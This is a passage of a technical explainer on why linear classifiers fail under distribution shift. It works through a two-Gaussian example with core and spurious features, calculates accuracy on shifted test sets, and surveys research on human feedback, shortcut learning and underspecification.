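# Human feedback that generalises out of distribution: repairing a classifier that fails when the data shift

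## Two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and the forms of human feedback

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Developers fit the rule to labelled examples and then apply it to unlabelled inputs. The examples come from a training distribution, which describes which inputs occur and how often. The later inputs come from a test distribution. If the two distributions differ, the classifier has to work out of distribution, and its accuracy can drop to the level of guessing on a task that a person would still find easy. Human feedback is one way to repair such a classifier. Someone supplies information that the training data left out, which can be as small as one more label or as broad as a statement about which parts of the input matter.

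Two Gaussian classes and a straight line between them are enough to show the problem. A Gaussian class is a cloud of points whose features (the numbers that describe each input) follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The mean is the centre of the cloud, the variance measures the spread around it, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If every feature has a variance of one and the features vary independently, the cloud is round. Along any direction through a round cloud, about 68% of the points lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 3 in 100,000 lie more than four standard deviations from it on a given side.

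A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, the offset. For two features the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and its sign determines whether the classifier predicts the positive or negative class. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, a straight line at right angles to the weight vector (w₁, w₂). Doubling the weights and the offset changes no prediction, so with no offset the predictions depend only on the ratio of the weights. Dividing a point's score by the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²), gives its distance from the boundary. The margin of a classifier that separates the training classes is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point.

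Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label. With two classes of equal size, a coin toss scores 50%, referred to below as "chance". If a classifier scores far below 50%, reversing every prediction would beat chance. Measured accuracy varies with the sample of test examples. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) calculate in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* that about 2,500 test examples reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to one percentage point in the worst case. The estimate holds only for the distribution those examples came from.

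### The running example

The training data have two features and two classes of equal size. The positive class has mean (4, 12) and the negative class has mean (−4, −12), both with unit variance in each feature. The correct label is the sign of the first feature. This label matches class membership for all but about 3 points in 100,000, because the first feature has the wrong sign only when it is more than four standard deviations from its class mean.

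The fitted classifier has weights proportional to (1, 3) and no offset, so its score is x₁ + 3x₂. At the positive mean the score is 4 + 36 = 40. The weight vector has length √10 ≈ 3.16, so this mean is 12.6 standard deviations from the boundary, and the negative mean is equally far away on the other side. The chance that a point strays far enough from its mean to cross the boundary is below one in 10³⁶. In any dataset of realistic size, the fitted classifier therefore assigns every training point to the class it was drawn from. It mislabels only the 3 or so points in 100,000 whose first feature has the unexpected sign for their class.

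Much simpler rules do nearly as well on these data. The boundary is four standard deviations from each class mean for a rule that uses only the first feature, and twelve for a rule that uses only the second. The fitted classifier and both of these rules would be almost indistinguishable from perfect on a held-out sample from the training distribution. If the class means move, however, the fitted classifier's accuracy can fall to 50% or less even when the sign of the first feature is still the correct label.

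### Why three fitting methods agree

Three standard fitting methods produce almost the same line, so the heavy weight on the second feature is unlikely to come from the choice of method.

Linear discriminant analysis fits a Gaussian with the same spread to each class and assigns a point to the class under which it is more probable. For two round clouds of the same size, that is the class with the nearer mean. The boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the means, and the weights are proportional to the difference between the means, here (8, 24), so their ratio is 1 to 3. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) derives this for the same kind of model, with two unit-variance features whose means differ in size. The resulting error is the normal tail probability beyond √(μ₁² + μ₂²), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distances of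 the two feature means from zero. With distances of 4 and 12, the square root is the 12.6 above.

Logistic regression models the probability of the positive label directly, as an S-shaped function of the score, without modelling the clouds. It looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. For the running example the true log-odds of the positive class are 8x₁ + 24x₂, so with unlimited data the method would recover exactly these weights. With a finite sample, some line separates the classes without error, and scaling up the weights of such a line always improves the fit slightly, so no best finite weights exist. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the loss, the direction of the weights converges very slowly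 to that of the maximum-margin classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the length of the weight vector grows without limit while its direction settles. In the running example the direction needs to change little, because the first step from zero weights already points along (4, 12), the average of the training points after a change of sign for the negative ones.

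The maximum-margin classifier is the linear rule that separates the training classes with the largest distance to the nearest points. It depends only on the few points on the facing edges of the two clouds. Because the clouds are round and of equal size, the widest gap between them runs roughly along the line that joins their centres. The exact positions of those edge points tilt the result away from (1, 3), typically by a few degrees.

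This agreement depends on the example having two features and round, well-separated classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression on other Gaussian data and found that either could generalise better, depending on how strong the misleading correlation was and how noisy the remaining features were. In the running example, though, swapping one of the three methods for another will not repair the classifier, because the weight on the second feature comes from the data.

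### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, and researchers classify it by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

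Zhang and colleagues give an everyday example of each. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs faces covariate shift when it is given cartoons. The name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a model trained in one region and used in another faces concept shift. When a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a diagnostic model faces label shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines concept shift more narrowly, requiring the distribution of inputs to stay fixed, and describes the difference between covariate and label shift as subtle. Zhang and colleagues point out that covariate and label shift can even occur together when the input fully determines the label. The running example comes close to this case, and moving its class means counts as covariate shift only while the sign of the first feature still determines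 the label.

The sorting matters because it limits what anyone can learn without new labels. Suppose every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", while the pictures stay the same. Unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues use this case to show that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption linking the two distributions. Human feedback is one source of such assumptions.

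### Core and spurious features

A core feature determines the correct label, while a spurious feature merely correlates with the label in the training data. In the running example, the first feature is core and the second is spurious, although nothing in the training points shows which is which.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained a logistic regression to distinguish huskies from wolves on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose, so it misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf. In this example, the animal is the core feature and the snow is the spurious one.

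The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten predictions, eight of them correct. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures together with the image regions behind each prediction. After that, only three trusted it, and 25 named the background. The experiment was small, and the classifier's flaw was unusually obvious. Still, the students presumably already knew that snow in a picture does not make the animal a wolf, and most of them had been unable to see what the classifier relied on.

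This kind of failure can happen even when the core feature is strong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks in which the core feature, which they call invariant, predicts the label perfectly. In their standard example, cows appear mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. The simplest version uses one number for the animal and one for the background. Its training data include a minority of cows on sand and camels on grass, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. They also show that in richer data such exceptions are often not enough to prevent the failure. The running example has no exceptions, because a positive training point with a negative second feature would have to lie twelve standard deviations from its mean. The training data therefore give the classifier no reason to avoid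 using that feature.

An ordinary test score will not expose the problem either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test splits often share the training data's spurious correlations, so accuracy stays high throughout development. The husky researchers compared a classifier of newsgroup posts with a second version, trained after they had removed many words that do not generalise from the data. The original was more accurate on the usual test split (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a separate collection of religious texts (57.3% against 69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have kept the model that generalised worse, whereas crowd workers who saw explanations of both models' predictions mostly picked the better one.

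### Six forms of feedback

Someone who knows that the first feature decides the label can convey this through several forms of feedback. For the running example, the table gives one message of each form and the condition it places on the weights of a linear classifier without an offset. In the last two rows, "better" means having a higher first feature.

| Form of feedback | What the person states | Condition on the weights |
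|---|---|---|
| Label | The point (4, −12) is positive. | 4w₁ − 12w₂ > 0 |
| Choice between rules | The sign of the first feature is the right rule; the sign of the second is not. | (1, 0) rather than (0, 1) |
| Marked feature | The first feature justifies the label and the second does not. | w₂ = 0 |
| Edited example | Changing the positive point (4, 12) to (4, −12) leaves it positive. | 4w₁ − 12w₂ > 0 |
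| Comparison | The option (2, 0) is better than the option (1, 5). | w₁ − 5w₂ > 0 |
| Tie | The options (4, 12) and (4, −12) are equally good. | w₂ = 0 |

The fitted classifier, with weights (1, 3), violates all six conditions. In practice, training usually adds each piece of feedback to the loss as an extra term, so the new weights may meet its condition only approximately.

Marking a feature is a form of feature feedback, in which a person states which parts of the input justify the label. Comparisons and ties are more familiar from language models, where people judge pairs of responses. They belong in the same table because the mathematics is nearly the same. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a model whose scores are linear in fixed features, a standard method of training on such judgements amounts to logistic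 regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A tie is a pair of options that a person judges equally good. The most useful ties pair responses that have the same core features but different spurious ones, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines ties this way.

Some rows share a condition but require different things of the person. Someone can label (4, −12) only after coming across such a point, which in practice means waiting for the shift. An editor can make up the point beforehand, but must decide which feature to change. To mark the second feature as irrelevant, a person must be able to name it, while to report a tie they only have to judge that two options are equally good. Neither of these last two forms of feedback fixes the sign of w₁, so both need ordinary labels or comparisons alongside them.

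The conditions also differ in how tightly they constrain the weights. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the work on ties, explains geometrically that a strict preference confines the weights to one side of a boundary, while a tie places them on the boundary itself. A label works like a strict preference, and the freedom this leaves can be harmful. For example, weights of (1, −3) satisfy the label in the table, with a score of 40 at (4, −12), but wrongly give −32 at (4, 12), the centre of the original positive class. A classifier refitted in this way would handle the new data and fail on the old. If w₂ is zero, by contrast, changes in the second feature cannot affect a prediction, though few real models have a spurious feature confined to one coordinate. Anyone repairing a classifier therefore needs to know whether a form of feedback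 repairs only the shift on which people gave it or other shifts too.

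## Working out the accuracy after the class means move

A linear classifier reduces every input to a single score, so its accuracy on two Gaussian classes depends only on two bell curves, one for each class's scores. The calculation is short enough to do by hand wherever the class means have moved.

### The accuracy of a fixed rule

If a class has mean m and its features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its scores are also normally distributed, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is normal. The mean score is w·m + b, where w·m is short for w₁m₁ + w₂m₂. The standard deviation of the scores is σ|w|, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. Dividing the mean score by this standard deviation gives the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary in standard deviations. Geometrically, this projects the class's points onto the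 direction of the weights, since movement parallel to the boundary does not change the score.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(4) is 99.997%. A positive point receives the right prediction when its score is above zero, and a negative point when its score is below zero. If the class means are m₊ and m₋ and the classes are equally large, then

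accuracy = ½ Φ((w·m₊ + b) / (σ|w|)) + ½ Φ(−(w·m₋ + b) / (σ|w|)).

For classes of unequal size, their shares of the data replace the two halves.

The formula simplifies when the class means lie at v and −v and the rule has no offset. The two terms are then equal, and

accuracy = Φ(w·v / (σ|w|)) = Φ(|v| cos θ / σ),

where θ is the angle between v and the weight vector. The length |v| measures how far apart the classes are. The best linear rule for these classes points along v and scores Φ(|v|/σ). Any other rule keeps only the fraction cos θ of that distance, and beyond 90° the fraction is negative.

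A simulation in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) closely matches the formula. With one feature, class means at plus and minus 1, and unit variance, the formula gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.13%. The trained classifier scored 84.12% on 100,000 test points. Hayes warns against applying conclusions from this model to real data, because a linear classifier on Gaussian classes could learn when its training inputs were heavily corrupted, while an image network could not.

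The formula counts agreement with class membership rather than with the correct label, but the two differ too rarely in the four test sets to affect the rounded figures below.

### The four test sets

On the training distribution, v points in the same direction as the fitted weights (1, 3), so the cosine is 1 and the formula gives a distance of 12.6 standard deviations, as before. Each test-set score must again be divided by 3.16, the length of the weight vector.

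In the rotated test set, the difference between the class means, v, is (12, −4). It is as long as in training, so the classes are as easy to separate as before. But it is at right angles to the weights, so its score is 12 − 12 = 0. The decision boundary runs through the centre of both clouds, and the accuracy is Φ(0) = 50%.

The offset test set needs the longer formula because both classes have moved up by 24 in the second feature, so their means are no longer mirror images. The positive mean (4, 36) scores 4 + 108 = 112, which is 35 standard deviations on the correct side. The negative mean (−4, 12) scores −4 + 36 = 32, which is 10 standard deviations on the wrong side. The classifier therefore predicts "positive" for practically every point, and its accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50%.

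In the faded test set, v is (4, 0) and its score is 4. Dividing by 3.16 gives 1.26, and Φ(1.26) is about 90%. In the reversed test set, v is (4, −12) and its score is 4 − 36 = −32, which puts both means 10 standard deviations on the wrong side. The chance of a correct prediction is about 2 in 10²⁴, so the accuracy is effectively 0%.

The table compares these results with those of two simpler rules, one that uses only the sign of the first feature and one that uses only the sign of the second.

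| Test set | Positive mean | Negative mean | Fitted, positive class | Fitted, negative class | Fitted, overall | First feature alone | Second feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | (12, −4) | (−12, 4) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Offset | (4, 36) | (−4, 12) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Faded | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Reversed | (4, −12) | (−4, 12) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

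The first feature's class means are 12 standard deviations from zero in the rotated set and 4 in the others, always on the correct side of zero. A rule with weights (1, 0) therefore scores about 100% on every set. All four failures come from the weight of 3 on the second feature.

### What the errors look like in a small labelled sample

Overall accuracy is 50% on both the rotated and the offset test sets, but the errors are split differently between the classes. Suppose someone labels ten points from each class. On the offset set, the classifier gets all ten positives right and all ten negatives wrong. On the rotated set, it gets about five right in each class. It gets all 20 points wrong on the reversed set and about two wrong on the faded set.

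Four labels per class are usually enough to tell these cases apart, provided that the person counts errors separately for each class. Only one sample in 256 from the rotated set would show the offset pattern, with all four right in one class and all four wrong in the other. Getting all eight wrong, as on the reversed set, would be equally rare. Telling the rotated set from the faded one is less certain. The classifier gets at least seven of the eight right in about 80% of samples from the faded set and about 3.5% of samples from the rotated set.

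In the rotated set, the errors also follow a pattern within each class. The misclassified positives are the ones with x₁ + 3x₂ below zero, and most of them have a lower second feature than is usual for their class. With more labels, a plot would show a straight line through the middle of each class, separating the errors from the correctly classified points.

Even if every label is wrong, the cause may be unclear, because the swapped test set, where the labelling rule has changed, produces the same pattern. Some of these failures also show signs in the scores before anyone supplies a label.

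Class-by-class counts matter outside the running example too. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes models that detect tumours in patches of breast tissue and are tested on images from a hospital absent from their training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% to 95%. The hospitals differ largely in how they stain and photograph the tissue. A change of stain affects healthy and cancerous patches alike, so an offset is one plausible explanation for the models near 50%. Measuring accuracy separately on healthy and cancerous patches would help to test this explanation.

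### Why a faded feature seldom brings accuracy down to chance

A spurious feature that fades stops helping the classifier, but it doesn't favour the wrong class. In the faded test set, it adds noise to the score with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, while the core feature still contributes 4 in the right direction on average. Accuracy therefore stays above 50% as long as the weight on the core feature has the right sign.

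How far above depends on how unequal the weights are. With unit variances and weights proportional to the training means μ₁ and μ₂, accuracy after fading is Φ(μ₁² / √(μ₁² + μ₂²)). For means of 4 and 12, this gives the earlier figure of 90%. For accuracy to fall to 55%, the second feature's training mean would have to be about 127, more than 30 times the core feature's.

Accuracy falls to chance when something cancels the core feature's contribution, and a weak reversal of the spurious feature is enough. Suppose the first feature's mean stays at 4 and the second feature's mean moves down from 12. Accuracy is 90% when the second mean reaches zero and 50% when it reaches −1⅓, a reversal at a ninth of the original strength. At −4 the accuracy is 0.6%. Testing a model only with the spurious feature removed could therefore badly mislead someone about the effect of a modest reversal.

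Offsets behave differently because they help one class and harm the other. If both classes move up together in the second feature, accuracy is still 99.96% after a move of 10. It falls to 75% at 13.3, when the negative mean reaches the boundary, and to 50.3% at 16. With equal class sizes, accuracy never goes below 50%, however large the offset. With unequal sizes, it approaches the fraction of all points that belong to the class on the correct side, so if a tenth of the points were positive, accuracy would approach 10%.

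*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* includes two image experiments of this kind. Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to every picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, regardless of class. They then made the line brighter in the test pictures, as a camera fault might, and the accuracy of a standard image network fell by 27% or more. In the other experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, with no visible relation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test photograph was tinted green. In both experiments the change was the same for all classes, so a check for features that correlate with the label could have missed the problem.

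A rotation gives exactly 50% accuracy only if the two contributions cancel exactly. In the running example, v = (12, −3) would give 83% and v = (12, −5) would give 17%. With many features, though, the contributions usually almost cancel when the difference between the classes moves to an unrelated direction, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With 1,000 features and a mean vector as long as the one in the running example, a random new direction gives an accuracy between 34% and 66% about two-thirds of the time. With 10,000 features, that range narrows to 45–55%.

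The result is very different if a random movement is added to the original means instead of replacing them. *Accuracy on the Line* contains a theorem about this case, for two round Gaussian classes and a rule chosen without knowledge of the movement. With 1,000 features, a random addition as long as the original mean vector would, in 95% of cases, change the distance to the boundary by at most about 1.1 standard deviations, which hardly matters when the distance is 12.6. The guarantee does not hold if the movement depends on the rule's weights. A shift that reverses a spurious feature effectively does depend on them, because training has already put a large weight on that feature.

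*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* found that reversing an extremely strong spurious correlation in clinical data took models trained in the ordinary way below chance. Methods designed for such shifts did better, but still performed far worse than a model trained without the correlation.

It is harder to say how often shifts in practice resemble reversals. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ordinary training often gives the best accuracy on shifted data in popular benchmarks. They argue that many of these benchmarks lack the shifts that would make spurious features harmful. Average accuracy can also hide a reversal that affects only some inputs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang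 and colleagues (2025) found subsets of several widely used test sets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. A good average on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would stay accurate under a reversal.

### Why the fitted weights favour the second feature

In the running example, the second feature is better evidence of class membership than the first, because its class means are three times as far apart with the same spread around each. A feature with class means at plus and minus μ and standard deviation σ adds 2μx/σ² to the log-odds of the positive class, which gives the weights of 8 and 24 in the true log-odds. The second feature accounts for 144 parts out of 160 of the squared distance between the class means.

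The same preference follows from the margin. To give the class means scores of plus and minus 1, a rule needs a weight of 1/4 if it uses only the first feature, or 1/12 if it uses only the second. The shortest weight vector that gives these scores combines the features in the ratio 1 to 3 and has length 0.079, less than a third of the 0.25 needed with the first feature alone. Finding the shortest weight vector for a required minimum score is the same problem as finding the widest margin, so maximum-margin fitting puts more weight on the feature with the larger separation.

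Ordinary accuracy plays almost no part in this, because the first feature alone does nearly as well on the training distribution. Garg and colleagues calculate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a single rule to also handle a group in which the spurious feature has the opposite sign. With a core mean of 1 and a spurious mean of 2, the loss is 14.6 percentage points. A strong core feature therefore keeps the loss small, but the usual fitting methods still do not choose the robust rule.

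*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Each input had 300 features. One always equalled the label, which was either 1 or −1. The shortcut was either 10 or −10, and its sign matched the label's in 90% of training cases. The other 298 features were noise. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy. Even after 50,000 passes through the training set, it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut's sign matched the label's only 10% of the time.

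Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. If the shortcut faded, so that test examples were split evenly between the two groups, overall accuracy would be about 60%. The classifier had used the noise features to fit the training exceptions, and those features did not help on new exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin rule behaves this way when the exceptions are few and the shortcut's scale is large enough, even when there are fewer features than training examples.

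They propose a loss that pushes all training points towards the same margin. In their data, a rule with exactly equal margins can use only the perfect feature. This loss doesn't help in the running example, because both features vary by the same amount around their class means. Fitting the scores to a constant margin by least squares still gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3.

#### Geometric and statistical skew

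Nagarajan and colleagues describe two ways a spurious feature can keep its weight despite exceptions in the training data, such as cows on sand. The first, geometric skew, arises because a large set of points is harder to separate than a small one. As a dataset grows, more of its points lie close to the other class, and separating them by core features alone takes a longer weight vector. The few exceptions need only a short one. A maximum-margin classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the spurious feature for the majority and just enough of the core features to handle the exceptions.

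The running example shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose its training set had 10,000 ordinary points and ten exceptions from the reversed distribution. On average, the nearest ordinary point would lie about 0.15 from the line x₁ = 0, and the nearest exception about 2.5. Because of this difference, the maximum-margin boundary would tilt slightly, with weights of roughly (1, 0.1), but it would still score above 99% on the reversed test set. With thousands of image features, the effect can be much larger. In experiments with handwritten digits and an added two-valued feature, accuracy after a reversal fell steadily as the training correlation became stronger.

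Nagarajan and colleagues also give bounds for this effect. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for all the data, both using only core features. If the spurious feature takes the values plus and minus 1 and the rule has a margin of at least 1, the spurious weight lies approximately between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. With very few exceptions, r is close to zero and the weight is close to 1 or higher. Reversing the feature then lowers a margin of about 1 by about 2 or more, which changes the prediction. The running example has no exceptions, which Nagarajan and colleagues treat as the extreme case.

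Statistical skew concerns the path gradient descent takes. The first steps follow the sign-adjusted average of the training points, as in the running example. If a spurious feature of size B agrees with the label in a share p of cases, it contributes (2p − 1)B to this average. Later steps are much smaller because the loss on well-classified points is nearly zero. Even when the maximum-margin rule would ignore the spurious feature, the feature's share of the score shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

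To isolate this effect, the researchers built a dataset with equal numbers of agreeing and contradicting images, then duplicated the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, for both digits and photographs. In the running example, no amount of extra training would help, because the maximum-margin rule also has weights close to the ratio 1 to 3.

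#### The part played by regularisation

Regularisation, which usually means penalising large weights, can strengthen the preference for widely varying features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed ridge regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. In their model, the target is a linear function of many core features plus noise, and the spurious features are related to the target only through their correlation with the core ones. They measured reliance on the spurious features by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still followed the original target.

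Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, the reliance on spurious features was close to zero. It rose as λ increased from zero, and it was stronger when the spurious features varied widely along a few directions or were more closely tied to the core features. In photographs of boats and trucks, evening out the variation in the background before training reduced the reliance.

To see why, suppose the training data in the running example recorded the value of the first feature instead of a class label. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares would recover the weights (1, 0) exactly. With a penalty, the ratio of the second weight to the first becomes 48λ / (161 + 17λ). This ratio rises from 0.27 at λ = 1 to 1.45 at λ = 10, because a small weight on the second feature, which varies more, can replace a larger weight on the first. Once λ exceeds about 1.3, the rule scores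 below 50% on the reversed test set. With class labels of plus and minus 1 as the target, the ratio is 3 even without a penalty, because a label records only which side of the boundary a point is on, not its distance from it.

Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the training distribution does not solve the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under conditions that include enough training examples, that the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising. They also show that models with many more random features than training examples act like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when λ is zero. This may help explain why the small neural networks in their experiments kept using spurious features with almost no explicit regularisation. Their theory covers regression, so for classifiers it supports only the direction of the effect.

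More data from the same distribution would not repair the fitted classifier either, since a larger sample only brings its weights closer to the ratio 1 to 3. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, by Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, gives a related result for ridge regression when the labelling rule itself changes at test time and all features have the same variance. If the true weights keep their length but turn by more than 60°, adding training data increases the test error.

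Some training settings do make a difference in deep networks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that larger gradient descent steps reduced reliance on spurious features across a range of image datasets. The paper attributes the benefit to training examples that contradict the spurious feature and that the network confidently gets wrong. In the paper's artificially constructed datasets, such examples made up 2.5% to 10% of the training data. The running example has none, so even with larger steps the classifier would have no such errors to learn from.

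## Deciding whether the labelling rule changed or was never pinned down

The four test sets differ from the training data in where the clouds lie. Whether they all count as covariate shift depends on what makes a point positive, which might be the cloud it came from or the sign of its first feature. These two rules agree so often in training that a set of 10,000 points has only a 27% chance of containing even one point on which they differ.

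Suppose labels follow the clouds. The log-odds of the positive class are 8x₁ + 24x₂ in training, as before, and 24x₁ − 8x₂ on the rotated test set. At the point (12, −4), the training formula gives 96 − 96 = 0, so each label has a probability of one half. The rotated formula gives 288 + 32 = 320, which makes a positive label practically certain. The probability of the label at the same input has changed, so this is concept shift. The other three moves also cause concept shift.

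| Test set | Log-odds if labels follow the clouds | Example point | Training log-odds there | New log-odds there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 24x₁ − 8x₂ | (12, −4) | 0 | 320 |
| Offset | 8x₁ + 24x₂ − 576 | (−4, 12) | 256 | −320 |
| Faded | 8x₁ | (4, −2) | −16 | 32 |
| Reversed | 8x₁ − 24x₂ | (4, −12) | −256 | 320 |

If labels follow the sign of the first feature instead, as they do in the running example, only the inputs have moved and the shift is covariate. Simulating the same clouds with the other convention would give nearly the same points, labels and accuracies, but the shift would be concept shift. *Accuracy on the Line* uses that other convention in its Gaussian model, where the label determines the mean around which each input is drawn.

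The name also depends on which features were recorded. If the data contained only the second feature, a value of −4 would go with a negative label in training and a positive one on the rotated set. The rule would seem to have changed, although the sign of the first feature still decided every label. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that a reduced set of features is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift only if it keeps all the information about the label in the full set.

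Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, produced this effect with US census data. They trained a model to predict employment using West Virginia data that left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their analysis attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the labelling rule. A new model trained on the West Virginia data with education added reached 70% in Maryland.

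*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the probability of a label has no unique value at inputs the training distribution never produces, so a change in the labelling rule is undefined there. Gaussian clouds extend everywhere, so the training formula does have a value at (12, −4). But that point is 17.9 standard deviations from both training means, so nobody could estimate the value from data without assuming the formula's shape.

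### A rule that is right everywhere stays right

A rule that is the best possible at every input remains the best possible under covariate shift, where the frequencies of the inputs change but the probability p(x) of a positive label at each input x does not. A rule that predicts the more probable label is wrong at x with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)), and no other rule does better there. The error on a whole distribution is the average of these errors, weighted by how often each input occurs. Covariate shift changes only the weights, so the rule still has the smallest average error.

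A classifier that always picks the more probable of two labels can still lose accuracy if the new inputs are more ambiguous. Its accuracy cannot fall below 50%, because the more probable label always has a probability of at least one half. It reaches 50% only if both labels are equally likely for every new input.

*On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Kouw and Loog, 2016) builds a true covariate shift from Gaussian classes by computing the label probabilities from the training classes, choosing a new distribution of inputs and applying the old probabilities to it. If the rotated inputs were labelled this way, using the training log-odds of 8x₁ + 24x₂, the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 0 would divide each cloud into a mostly positive half and a mostly negative half, and the fitted classifier would score about 98%. It scores 50% on the actual rotated test set because the same inputs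 have different labels there.

If a classifier collapses on classes that are still easy to tell apart, therefore, either the labelling rule has changed or the fitted rule was already wrong at inputs that the training data hardly covered. *Shift Happens* (2021) likewise states that covariate shift can harm a classifier unless it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it predicts the more probable label at every input.

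Ordinary fitting sometimes finds such a rule. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models that can express the true label probabilities. Under certain conditions, maximum likelihood on the training data also works on shifted inputs, with a bound on the excess loss that is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. The bound is larger when predictions on the test inputs depend on weights about which the training data carry little information. The theorem gives no protection in the running example, for two reasons. A logistic model with finite weights cannot express an abrupt change at x₁ = 0, and almost no training points carry information about the weights, because a point does so only if the model gives both labels a non-negligible probability.

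### Underspecification

The fitted classifier fails on the four test sets because the task is underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. The sign of x₁ and the sign of x₂ are two such rules, and they give opposite labels at almost every point in the rotated test set.

Any weight vector within 71.6° of (1, 3) separates the training classes at least as well as the first feature alone, so the acceptable directions span 143°. Across this range, accuracy on the rotated set goes from 100% for weights of (1, 0), through 50% for the fitted classifier, to 0% for weights of (−4, 3). Training accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which of these directions a rule should use.

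D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem also affects deep networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs and varied only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The spread is evidence of underspecification, but the seed explains only a small part of the failure, since most of the 56-point fall was common to all the copies.

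A later experiment with two clearly defined rules produced a much wider split. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every positive training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every negative string had neither property. A model could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

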